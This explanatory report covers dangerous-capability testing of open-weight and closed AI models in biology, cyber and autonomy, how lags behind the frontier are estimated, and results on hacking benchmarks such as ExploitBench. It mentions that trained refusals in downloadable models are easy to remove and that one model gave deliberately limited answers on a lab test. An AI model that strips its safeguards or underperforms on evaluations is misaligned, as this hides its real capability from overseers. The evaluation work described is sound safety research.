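# Dangerous-capability test results for open-weight and older AI models

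## What is being tested, and what made closed models need safeguards?

A dangerous-capability test measures whether an AI model has skills that could cause severe harm, regardless of how people normally use the model. Most of these tests cover biology, cybersecurity or autonomy. Biology matters because knowledge used in medicine can also help someone make weapons, and cybersecurity matters because defenders and attackers both look for flaws in software. Autonomy is a model's ability to carry out long tasks without human direction.

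Two government bodies publish much of the evidence on models that anyone can download. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, studied more than 30 leading systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The two sometimes work together, as they did in July 2026 on the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, which covers a model from the company Moonshot AI.

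Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI test their own models before release and publish the results in documents called system cards. Several outside groups contribute too. SecureBio writes tests of virology and laboratory skill and evaluates models for developers. Irregular tests models on hacking exercises. METR, a non-profit, measures the length of tasks a model can complete alone, and the research institute Epoch AI estimates how far downloadable models lag behind the leading models. SaferAI grades the safety policies that AI companies publish.

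### Open-weight, closed and older models

A language model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that developers adjust during training and that determine how the model responds. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, such as GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. A closed model, such as Claude Opus 4, stays on the servers of its developer or a partner, and users can only send it requests. The frontier is the group of most capable models available at a given date, and an older model is one that was at or near the frontier until others overtook it.

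Some releases fall between the two extremes, such as those that only approved applicants can download. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) places the important boundary at the point where the public can download the weights. The developer can update its filters, cut off a user or shut the system down only before that point. Afterwards, it cannot recall the model, because copies sit on private machines and their owners can share them. It also cannot monitor use, because requests no longer travel through its servers. It can publish a corrected version, but nobody who holds the earlier one has to switch.

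AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the resulting risk of misuse as persistent and irreversible when a model has dangerous skills. The institute also lists benefits of open-weight models: an organization can run one without sending data to anyone, adapt it to a particular job and rely on it not to change, and some safety research requires access to the weights.

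Older closed models are included for comparison. If an open-weight model released today performs like a closed model from some months ago, anyone can now download a model with the skills that worried the closed model's developer at the time. In mid-2026, AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models in cyber skills.

### What a test item looks like

Evaluators use three main methods, which Zhang lists as automated assessments, expert red-teaming and human uplift trials. An automated assessment is a fixed set of tasks that software can score. In red-teaming, specialists probe the model by hand for dangerous knowledge or weak safeguards. An uplift trial compares people who work with the model to people who work without it.

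Many of the items are harmless in themselves. For biology, OpenAI adapted 108 questions from ProtocolQA, a public collection (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025). Each question contains a common published laboratory procedure with a glaring error added, and a description of the failed result. The test-taker has to say how to fix the procedure. Nineteen scientists with doctorates answered the same questions, and their median score was 42%. The test is only indirectly relevant to weapons, because someone who wanted to grow a pathogen would also need to work out why an experiment had failed.

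The standard cyber test is the capture-the-flag task, a hacking exercise in which the model has to find a hidden string of text. In the simplest kind, the model is given the encrypted string and has to decrypt it. These tasks are easy to score, but each tests only one skill, so evaluators also build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model must attempt an attack from start to finish.

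AISI tests autonomy with software tasks and with simplified versions of AI research and self-replication (a model copying itself to other computers). PortBench, from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), is a benign example of long unsupervised work. The model must rewrite a working command-line tool in another programming language, and hidden test cases check the result. CAISI classes this as software engineering, but it requires the same persistence as autonomy tests. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5% of AISI's software tasks that take a person at least an hour; by mid-2025 they completed more than 40%.

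### Capability, willingness and two kinds of safeguard

Capability is what a model can do, and willingness is whether it will do it when asked. A model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it, so evaluators who confuse the two can underestimate its capability. On a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30% of the time, and its score dipped. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company therefore counts refusals as correct answers when it decides whether a model has crossed a danger level.

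CAISI measures capability and willingness separately, and its results for GLM-5.2 show how much willingness depends on the wording of a request. The model refused most of 30 cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it never refused on ten tasks that asked it to develop exploits, which are code that uses a software flaw to take control of a program or machine.

Model-level safeguards are refusals that the developer trains into the model. System-level safeguards surround a hosted model and consist of filters that screen requests and answers, monitoring for suspicious patterns, and controls over who may hold an account. CAISI ran its capability tests on versions of the closed American models with the system-level safeguards turned off and the trained refusals left in place.

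Someone who downloads a model gets its trained refusals but not the system-level safeguards. AISI considers those refusals often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights, and they hardly interfered with its own tests of recent open-weight models. Better protections may come, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper et al., 2026) describes research on safety tools for open-weight models as limited and lists 16 unsolved technical problems. For now, an open-weight model's capability score is a fair guide to what a determined user could get from it, while a closed model's score has to be read together with the safeguards around it.

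### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of model skill at which a developer has committed to having certain stronger safeguards in place. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve company policies and lists such thresholds among their shared components.

A model met Anthropic's 2025 threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it could "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, producing or deploying them. OpenAI calls its corresponding level High. In biology, a model reaches High if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. In cybersecurity, it reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that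 matter in practice.

No test measures any of this directly, and words like "significantly" have no numerical definition. Developers rely on proxies, such as the laboratory questions above, and then on judgment. They also build in a margin of safety. Under the policy then in force, Anthropic had to apply the higher protections unless it could determine that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. In cybersecurity, OpenAI sets "canary thresholds", which are scores on proxy tests beyond which it no longer believes it can rule out High capability.

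Outside reviewers find the policies vague. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them for SaferAI against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, and the reviewers graded written commitments rather than conduct. Still, because the policies are vague, a threshold crossing reflects a company's decision, and different companies' crossings are not measured by the same standard.

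### Four closed models that received stronger protections

Four such decisions serve as reference points for judging open-weight models.

| Date | Closed model | Domain | What the developer did | Basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Biology | First release under its AI Safety Level 3 protections | Precaution |
| July 17, 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | Biology | First High rating for biological and chemical capability | Precaution |
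| February 5, 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | Cyber | First High rating for cybersecurity | Precaution |
| April 7, 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Cyber | Access for selected organizations only | Skills seen in testing |

Anthropic activated stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 although it had not established that the model crossed the threshold requiring them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the model clearly outperformed its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on proxy tasks, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tried before. The company could therefore no longer rule out the need for stronger protections. It also wanted experience with the new measures before they became necessary.

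The main addition was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful content, at first only on biological weapons. Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights, which developers of open-weight models release publicly. Anthropic kept the option of removing the protections if further tests showed that the model fell short of the threshold. A developer can't revise its safeguards in this way once it has released the weights.

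OpenAI's reasoning two months later was similar. ChatGPT agent could search the web, operate a browser and run code. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and the company judged that small gains could add up to a model that crosses it. The test results were mixed. SecureBio chose ten questions that depend on thorough literature searches. The agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. On 15 hard virology questions, the agent did no better than o3. Seven outside experts thought the agent would most help people with laboratory experience, but noted errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

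Fortune (2025) reported that the rating meant the model can meaningfully help novices, a firmer claim than OpenAI had made. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same precautionary rating.

The third decision followed the same pattern, this time for cyber capability. In its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card*, OpenAI had judged the preceding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, to be below High because its attacks were not consistent enough. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass the canary thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests: professional capture-the-flag tasks, a set of real flaws in web applications, and a cyber range. On at least two of these, it improved little or not at all on its predecessor. OpenAI reported no material change on the capture-the-flag tasks and a rise from 87% to 90% on the web flaws. It added that even excellent results on all three tests would not prove High capability, because the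 tests lack the active defenses of a real target.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less cautious and wrote that the model "hits" High, Fortune (2026) reported. The outside evidence favors the more cautious wording. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex did well on bounded tasks but completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, and Irregular described High as a conservative way to deploy a model. The rating's safeguards included automated monitoring and a trusted-access scheme for the more advanced skills.

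An open-weight model that matches one of these three has reached the level at which a developer could no longer rule out a danger, though nobody had shown that the danger existed.

Claude Mythos Preview is a stronger case because Anthropic had seen the worrying capability in use. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in the weeks before the announcement, nearly all without human steering. They included flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and one had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names the ability to build exploits as one of Anthropic's main reasons for holding the model back. Given two hours for each of 898 known flaws, Mythos Preview built a working exploit for the intended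 flaw in 157 cases, compared with 15 for Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier.

Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organizations so they could find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states in a footnote that the company's scaling policy did not require this step. Anthropic acted as a precaution because it was uncertain what harm would follow from general release. By October 2026, it offered security professionals three tiers of access to its most capable models, with fewer blocks for those who qualify.

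None of the four decisions concerns autonomy. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, which it defines as compressing two years of progress into one, but it was less confident in this judgment than it had been for any earlier model. OpenAI likewise placed GPT-5.3-Codex below High for AI self-improvement. Comparisons of open-weight and closed models on autonomy therefore have to rely on task scores alone.

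## How is a lag in months calculated?

A lag is the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model with the same score. Whoever calculates it must choose which tests produce the score and how close two scores must be to count as the same. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) put the leading Chinese open-weight model about eight months behind the frontier, while Epoch AI put open-weight models four months behind, a difference that comes mostly from method.

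### Subtracting release dates

The simplest method uses a single list of scores. An open-weight model's lag is the time between its release and that of the first closed model that scored at least as well. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this method to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines about ten tests. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, but that nine-point gap doesn't affect the calculated lag.

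The measured lag also depends heavily on the test. In November 2025, CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI had just released, and published scores but no lag in months. On SWE-Bench Verified, where a model fixes real software problems, Kimi scored 56%, while Claude Opus 4, by then more than five months old, scored 67%. On questions from the Stanford Math Tournament, Kimi scored 93%, which no closed model in the table matched; GPT-5 scored 92%. On a second mathematics test, OTIS-AIME 2025, Kimi scored 84% and GPT-5, released three months earlier, scored 92%. By these scores, Kimi was more than five months behind in software, three months behind on one mathematics test and not behind on the other. Overall, CAISI concluded that Kimi improved on earlier open-weight models but remained below GPT-5 and Opus 4 on hacking and software tasks that require many steps.

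Measuring the lag on many tests makes the result less dependent on any one of them. *How far behind are open models?* (Ihle and colleagues, 2026) uses 17 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, and divides each benchmark's scores into levels, usually five percentage points apart. The lag at each level is the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open-weight model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several levels on September 12, 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 crossed them on January 20, 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. This method produced about 110 such measurements.

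A lag can be calculated only for a level that open-weight models have already reached, because nobody knows how long they will take to match today's best closed model. The lag is the time between the first closed model reaching that level and the first open-weight model reaching it. In the data of Ihle and colleagues, Kimi K2.5 has a lag of about ten months on one test, although it was less than ten months behind the frontier. It has that lag because it was the first open-weight model to cross a level that a closed model had crossed ten months before.

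### Putting many tests on one scale

CAISI combines results across tests with item response theory, a method from the statistics of school exams. The method treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions, and estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. Averaging percentages across tests works badly because few models have taken every test, and a gain of five percentage points means different things on an easy test and a hard one.

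In the version CAISI uses, model i has an ability θᵢ and task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model solves a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. The fitting procedure finds the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce the table of successes and failures. It can place a model that skipped some tests, because other models' results show how hard the tasks it did attempt are.

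CAISI reports ability in points. The zero is arbitrary, so only differences matter, and CAISI sets the scale so that 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For any two models,

odds ratio = 10^(difference in points / 400)

Suppose the leading model solves a certain task 70% of the time. Its odds of success are 0.70 / 0.30, or about 2.33. A model 200 points lower has odds smaller by a factor of 10^(200/400), or about 3.16. Its odds are therefore about 0.74, which corresponds to a success rate of about 42%. CAISI reported a similar gap of 199 points in May 2026, when it gave Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800.

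The same 200-point gap means a smaller difference in success rates when the leader's rate is near 0% or 100%. If the leader succeeds 95% of the time, the weaker model still succeeds about 86% of the time. The formula also applies to single tasks, while a benchmark's overall score combines tasks that both models find easy with tasks that both fail. Overall scores therefore tend to be closer together than the point difference suggests.

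Epoch AI's counterpart is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which also combines many benchmarks into one number. One ECI point represents a much larger difference in capability than one point on CAISI's scale. GPT-5 scores 150 on the ECI, and GPT-5.5, released eight months later, scores 158.

### From points to months

To convert a gap in points into months, an evaluator needs to know how fast frontier models' scores rise. CAISI fits a straight line through the scores of each American model that beat all earlier American models. The line starts with OpenAI's o1 because frontier models began to reason at length before answering at that point. The lag is the number of months between the date the line passed the open-weight model's score and that model's release. This equals the number of points by which the model fell below the line at its release, divided by the line's slope in points per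 month.

The slopes in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Frontier's speed (invented) | Open model's shortfall | Lag | Its success rate where the leader's is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 points a month | 200 points | 8 months | 42% |
| 50 points a month | 200 points | 4 months | 42% |
| 50 points a month | 400 points | 8 months | 19% |

A shortfall of 200 points is a lag of eight months if the frontier advances 25 points a month, but only four months if it advances 50. A steady lag can also hide a growing shortfall. If the frontier sped up from 25 to 50 points a month and open-weight models stayed eight months behind, their shortfall would double to 400 points and their success rate on the example task would fall from 42% to 19%.

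Progress at the frontier has sped up. Epoch AI found that the frontier rose by 14 ECI points per year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points per year for non-reasoning models. An eight-point gap is therefore a lag of about seven months at the faster rate and sixteen months at the slower one. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that Moonshot AI's model of July 2026 was six months behind, a shorter lag than that of earlier open-weight models, but added that "the months are denser now," meaning that each month represents more progress.

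A lag in months measures how soon a skill that once worried a closed model's developer becomes available to anyone, but a gap in points is a better guide to how much stronger a defender with the best closed model would be than an attacker with the best open one.

### The published estimates

In its first ECI estimate, published in October 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed closed models by an average of 3.5 months, or seven points, since January 2023. The 90% confidence interval was 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied widely over that period. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini.

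The four-month lag estimated in May 2026 covers only January to May 2026, and the average shortfall had risen to eight points. The earlier estimate of three months has such a wide uncertainty interval that the rise to four is weak evidence that open-weight models were falling further behind.

CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag is based on a test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which performed about as well as GPT-5, a model from August 2025. DeepSeek also published results on benchmarks it chose itself, which CAISI interpreted as putting V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, models that were about two months old. DeepSeek estimated in its technical paper that the model trailed the frontier by roughly three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

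In July 2026, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before it. V4's lag was eight months, but some of the difference may come from a change in the tests. CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract-reasoning puzzles on which V4 had done badly, and added a test of exploit development. GLM-5.2 and V4 scored within about two percentage points of each other on seven of the eight tests they both took.

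| Published | Source | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Best available, 2023 to 2025 | 3 months on average |
| December 2025 | CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking | No figure |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months, from release dates |
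| 2026 | Ihle and colleagues | First to cross each level | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |

Neither CAISI nor Epoch AI appears to have published a newer general estimate, though Kimi K3's release would have been the obvious occasion for one. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lead, and that K3 then beat the best American models in one ranking of front-end coding. The joint assessment of K3 by UK AISI and CAISI covered only its cyber skills. Epoch AI has since measured lags in narrower fields. Its *Open-weight models* lists a September 2026 figure of about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, and Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* reported the October figure for hacking.

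### Why the estimates disagree

The choice of tests matters most in CAISI's case, and it drew the most detailed published criticism. In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a newsletter on open models, Brand and Lambert (2026) argued that three of the nine tests V4 took explain its low score. The three are ARC-AGI-2, which CAISI scored differently from the public leaderboard; PortBench, CAISI's private program-rewriting test; and a collection of capture-the-flag tasks. V4 attempted only a sample of the capture-the-flag tasks, and CAISI estimated the rest statistically.

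CAISI's scores largely support this. V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 percentage points on those three tests. On the other six, it was ahead four times and never more than five points behind, yet it finished 199 points lower on the combined scale. CAISI gave equal weight to each of five subject areas, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only test V4 took in one of them. However, both models scored above 90% on all three mathematics tests, and tests that easy can hardly separate strong models. The three disputed tests affect the result so much partly because they still leave room for higher scores. CAISI also fixed its list of tests before it saw the results, so it can't have chosen tests because V4 did badly on them.

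Brand and Lambert's second complaint also applied to Epoch AI. Both evaluators use a simple, standard harness (the software that gives a model tools and repeated turns) with a fixed token budget. Developers train their models to work in richer harnesses, and Brand and Lambert wanted each model tested in the one that suits it best. A better harness would probably raise the scores, but it could help closed models as much as open ones, so the effect on the lag is unclear. Brand thinks open-weight models are closer to the frontier than Lambert does.

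CAISI does not seem to have replied. In its evaluation of V4, it had already said that it used the same harness and budgets throughout so that results would be comparable. When assessing GLM-5.2, CAISI kept the standard harness for most tasks but made one adjustment for the model, using a mathematics prompt supplied by Z.ai. Without that prompt, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower.

Private tests usually produce longer lags. Ihle and colleagues found lags of four to six months on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on eight private ones, almost the same split as between the estimates from Epoch AI and CAISI. They suspect that developers of open-weight models train toward public tests or fail to remove the questions from their training data. Clark (2026) had a similar suspicion in *Import AI 465* about Kimi K3, whose strong scores came with some brittleness. Epoch AI accepts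 that its own estimate may be too short for this reason and because closed developers don't always release their best models.

I would not read the private figure as the true one, though.

The private tests also have biases, several of which lengthen the lag. To keep their questions secret, some evaluators run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose versions can perform slightly worse than the originals. OpenAI has access to most problems in FrontierMath, a private mathematics test, which could raise closed models' scores. Ihle and colleagues also relied on Claude Opus 4.7 to judge which measurements to accept, though they overruled it in several cases.

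Lambert (2026) argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that no fixed set of tests can establish how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The subjects that developers and testers care about change every 12 to 18 months, so open-weight models may catch up on coding while the leading companies move on to law or accounting, where good tests barely exist.

The estimates also compare different models. CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, while Epoch AI's headline figure compares open-weight models with closed ones. When Epoch AI used the same index to compare the two countries, it found an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range from four to 14. The choice of countries helps explain the dispute only for the early years, when Meta's Llama models were among the best open-weight ones. Ihle and colleagues repeated their analysis with Chinese models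 alone and got nearly the same results for the period since July 2024, so this choice can explain little of the disagreement in 2026.

For each day in its period, Epoch AI finds the best open-weight model available and the last day on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag is the time between those two days, and the published figure is the average over all days in the period. To test whether a closed model is significantly better, Epoch AI repeatedly draws random samples from its benchmark scores and recalculates the index. If the open-weight model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples, Epoch AI does not count the closed model as significantly better.

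Epoch AI's method differs from CAISI's comparison of V4 with GPT-5 in two ways, both of which shorten the lag. The first is the date from which the lag is counted. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores 153.5. If these were the only three models, K2.6 could be called eight months behind, counting from the release of GPT-5, which it matches, or five months behind, counting from the release of Gemini 3 Pro, the first model to outscore it. Epoch AI counts the second way.

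The other difference is that Epoch AI defines a tie generously. When it required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose from four months to six. The closed model that CAISI found most similar to GLM-5.2 was also six months old.

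## How good are open-weight models at separate hacking tasks?

In September 2025, CAISI compared three of DeepSeek's open-weight models with four American models on 19 benchmarks. One of the American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, was also open-weight. The gap was widest in cybersecurity and software engineering, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model, V3.1. CAISI did not estimate how many months behind DeepSeek was. Ten months later, CAISI and AISI each found that the best open-weight model did about as well on cyber tasks as a closed model released four months before it.

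### AISI's 70 tasks

AISI's first estimate of the cyber lag, published in July 2026, drew much of its evidence from 70 short tasks. Each tested a specific skill, such as exploiting a flaw, attacking a website, breaking encryption or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI graded the tasks by the experience a person would typically need. Eighteen require a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 require one to three years of security work, 19 require three to ten years, and eight require more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt.

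GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI had measured longer lags, of six to ten months, in internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for cyber capability, and about four months later anyone could download a model that performed similarly on these tasks.

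The match is least certain at the expert level, which has only eight tasks, each worth 12.5 percentage points. But AISI also ran its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, and the open-weight models still matched the same closed models. AISI thought its setup slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them. The narrowing of the gap since 2025 is harder for outsiders to check, because the earlier figures come from internal tests. The narrowing also may not last, since Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, brought some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had seen, and no open-weight model in the study had matched them.

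The open-weight models were also cheaper. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

| Open-weight model | Cost per task | Comparable closed model | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.28 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 |

These figures use the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed. Tasks that a model solves every time are probably easy, and a hard task could cost far more.

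Even so, a low price can partly make up for a low success rate. One Opus 4.5 solution costs as much as 44 DeepSeek attempts. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, at least one would succeed about 90% of the time. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. But an attacker who can easily tell when an attempt has worked can afford many failures.

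### Puzzles and exploits

CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8 and published it on July 17. On CAISI's combined cyber scale, GLM-5.2 was level with Opus 4.6, one of the two closed models it had matched on AISI's tasks. The two institutes used different tasks, so their results together are better evidence for a four-month lag than either result alone.

The assessment includes scores from two current tests. One of them, CTF-Archive, is a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges from a cybersecurity platform developed by Arizona State University. A model's score is the share of challenges it solves.

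The other test, *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), measures how far a model can get in turning a known flaw into an attack. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and several other browsers. V8 is a hard target with many layers of protection, and Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each flaw. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that later fixed it, so it doesn't have to find the flaw. Its task is to build the most powerful exploit it can.

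Lee and Brumley divide that work into 16 milestones in five stages. The model has to run the faulty code (two milestones), make it misbehave in a way the repaired version does not (three), read or alter memory inside the engine's protected area (four), do the same outside that area (five), and take over the program to run its own code (two). Software checks every milestone, so a model gets no credit for merely claiming success. The software records which lines of code ran, compares how the faulty and repaired versions behave, and tests memory access and takeover with random values that change on every run.

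CAISI reports the percentage of available milestones that a model reached. The figures after the ± signs are standard errors.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 21.4% ± 0.9 | 39.3% ± 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% ± 1.1 | 48.4% ± 3.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% ± 1.1 | 70.5% ± 2.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% ± 1.1 | 65.6% ± 2.8 |

GLM-5.2 was well behind all three. In its test of DeepSeek V4 Pro that spring, CAISI recorded 46% for Opus 4.6 on CTF-Archive, seven points above GLM-5.2's later score. The standard errors are large enough that this difference could be due to chance.

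The ExploitBench percentages make weak models look closer to strong ones than they are. The patch shows which lines are faulty, so nearly every model manages to run them, and Lee and Brumley treat this stage as a floor. This stage accounts for two of the 16 milestones, or 12.5% if all 16 are available for every flaw. On that assumption, GLM-5.2 scored about nine points above the floor and Mythos Preview scored about 45, five times as many.

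Lee and Brumley's own results, from May 2026, show how far slightly older open-weight models got. Each model had three runs at every flaw, with up to 300 turns per run, and its best results counted. For each stage, the table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached at least one milestone. The last column counts only full successes, in which the model ran its own code.

| Model | Made V8 misbehave | Access inside protected area | Access outside it | Ran its own code |
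|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 (open-weight) | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 (open-weight) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |

The open-weight models could often trigger a flaw but seldom make any use of it. The publicly available closed models usually got only one stage further. More turns would probably not have helped much, because the failed runs ended with widely varying amounts of their budget left.

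### Kimi K3 and the 41 flaws

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench when UK AISI and CAISI tested it in July 2026, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% earlier that month, so a difference of two or three points may reflect how the evaluators ran the test. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3 ran its own code on none of the 41 flaws, while the leading models did so on an average of 20.

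K3's overall score of 32% is a poor measure of how close it came to a working exploit, because it could have reached that score through many easy milestones or through fewer easy ones and some hard ones. A model that ran the faulty code and made it misbehave for every flaw, but never built any part of an exploit, would reach five of the 16 milestones, or 31%.

K3's score of zero out of 41 is more informative. If its true success rate on flaws like these were 2%, it would still fail on all 41 about 44% of the time. At 7%, it would do so about one time in 20. A rate above 7% is therefore unlikely, and a rate near the leaders' 49% is practically excluded. The result can't show that the rate is zero, and even a low rate could matter because an attacker may need only one exploit. The calculation also treats the flaws as independent, but all 41 come from the same engine, so the real uncertainty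 is larger.

K3 might also have had a success with a different harness. In Lee and Brumley's main test, GPT-5.5 failed to run its own code on any of the flaws, but it succeeded on one when they replaced their standard harness with OpenAI's own coding tool. Mythos Preview succeeded on 18, so a better harness would be more likely to raise K3's count from zero to a handful than to close the gap.

Failure on V8 also does not imply failure on software with weaker defenses. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports strong results on bounded tasks, including some in browser exploitation and memory corruption. K3 was particularly good at adapting public exploit techniques to unfamiliar conditions. It made some progress in open-ended vulnerability research on real targets but had no verified success. In July 2026, K3 could exploit some flaws, but evaluators had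 not seen it carry out an exploit from start to finish against a modern browser engine.

### Why the rankings change from test to test

Looking for software flaws is mainly a search problem. A model has to read a lot of code, suspect the right part and produce evidence of a flaw. Many tests accept a crash as evidence. CyberGym, for example, covers 1,507 known flaws in 188 software projects and mainly checks whether the model's input crashes the program in the expected way.

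A crash shows that a flaw is real, but it lets an attacker do little more than stop the program. An exploit has to turn the flaw into controlled access, often through several steps that each depend on the one before. A model that is good at finding flaws may not be able to complete all of those steps.

Capture-the-flag puzzles are known to have a solution, the writer has usually left a route to it, and the answer is recognizable once the model finds it. The puzzles also cover skills, such as breaking weak encryption, that hardly matter for attacking a browser engine. Broad knowledge and quick recognition of familiar tricks help more here than on ExploitBench.

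In CAISI's results, the gap between two models depends heavily on the test. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were less than three points apart on ExploitBench but 22 points apart on CTF-Archive. Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by 16.5 points on ExploitBench but trailed it by five on CTF-Archive, although that five-point gap could be chance. The ranking of open-weight models also varies by test. In Lee and Brumley's tests, Kimi K2.6 triggered more flaws in V8 than GLM-5.1 did, but only GLM-5.1 gained any access to memory. In Z.ai's own tests, its next model, GLM-5.3, beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym but trailed both on ExploitBench, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

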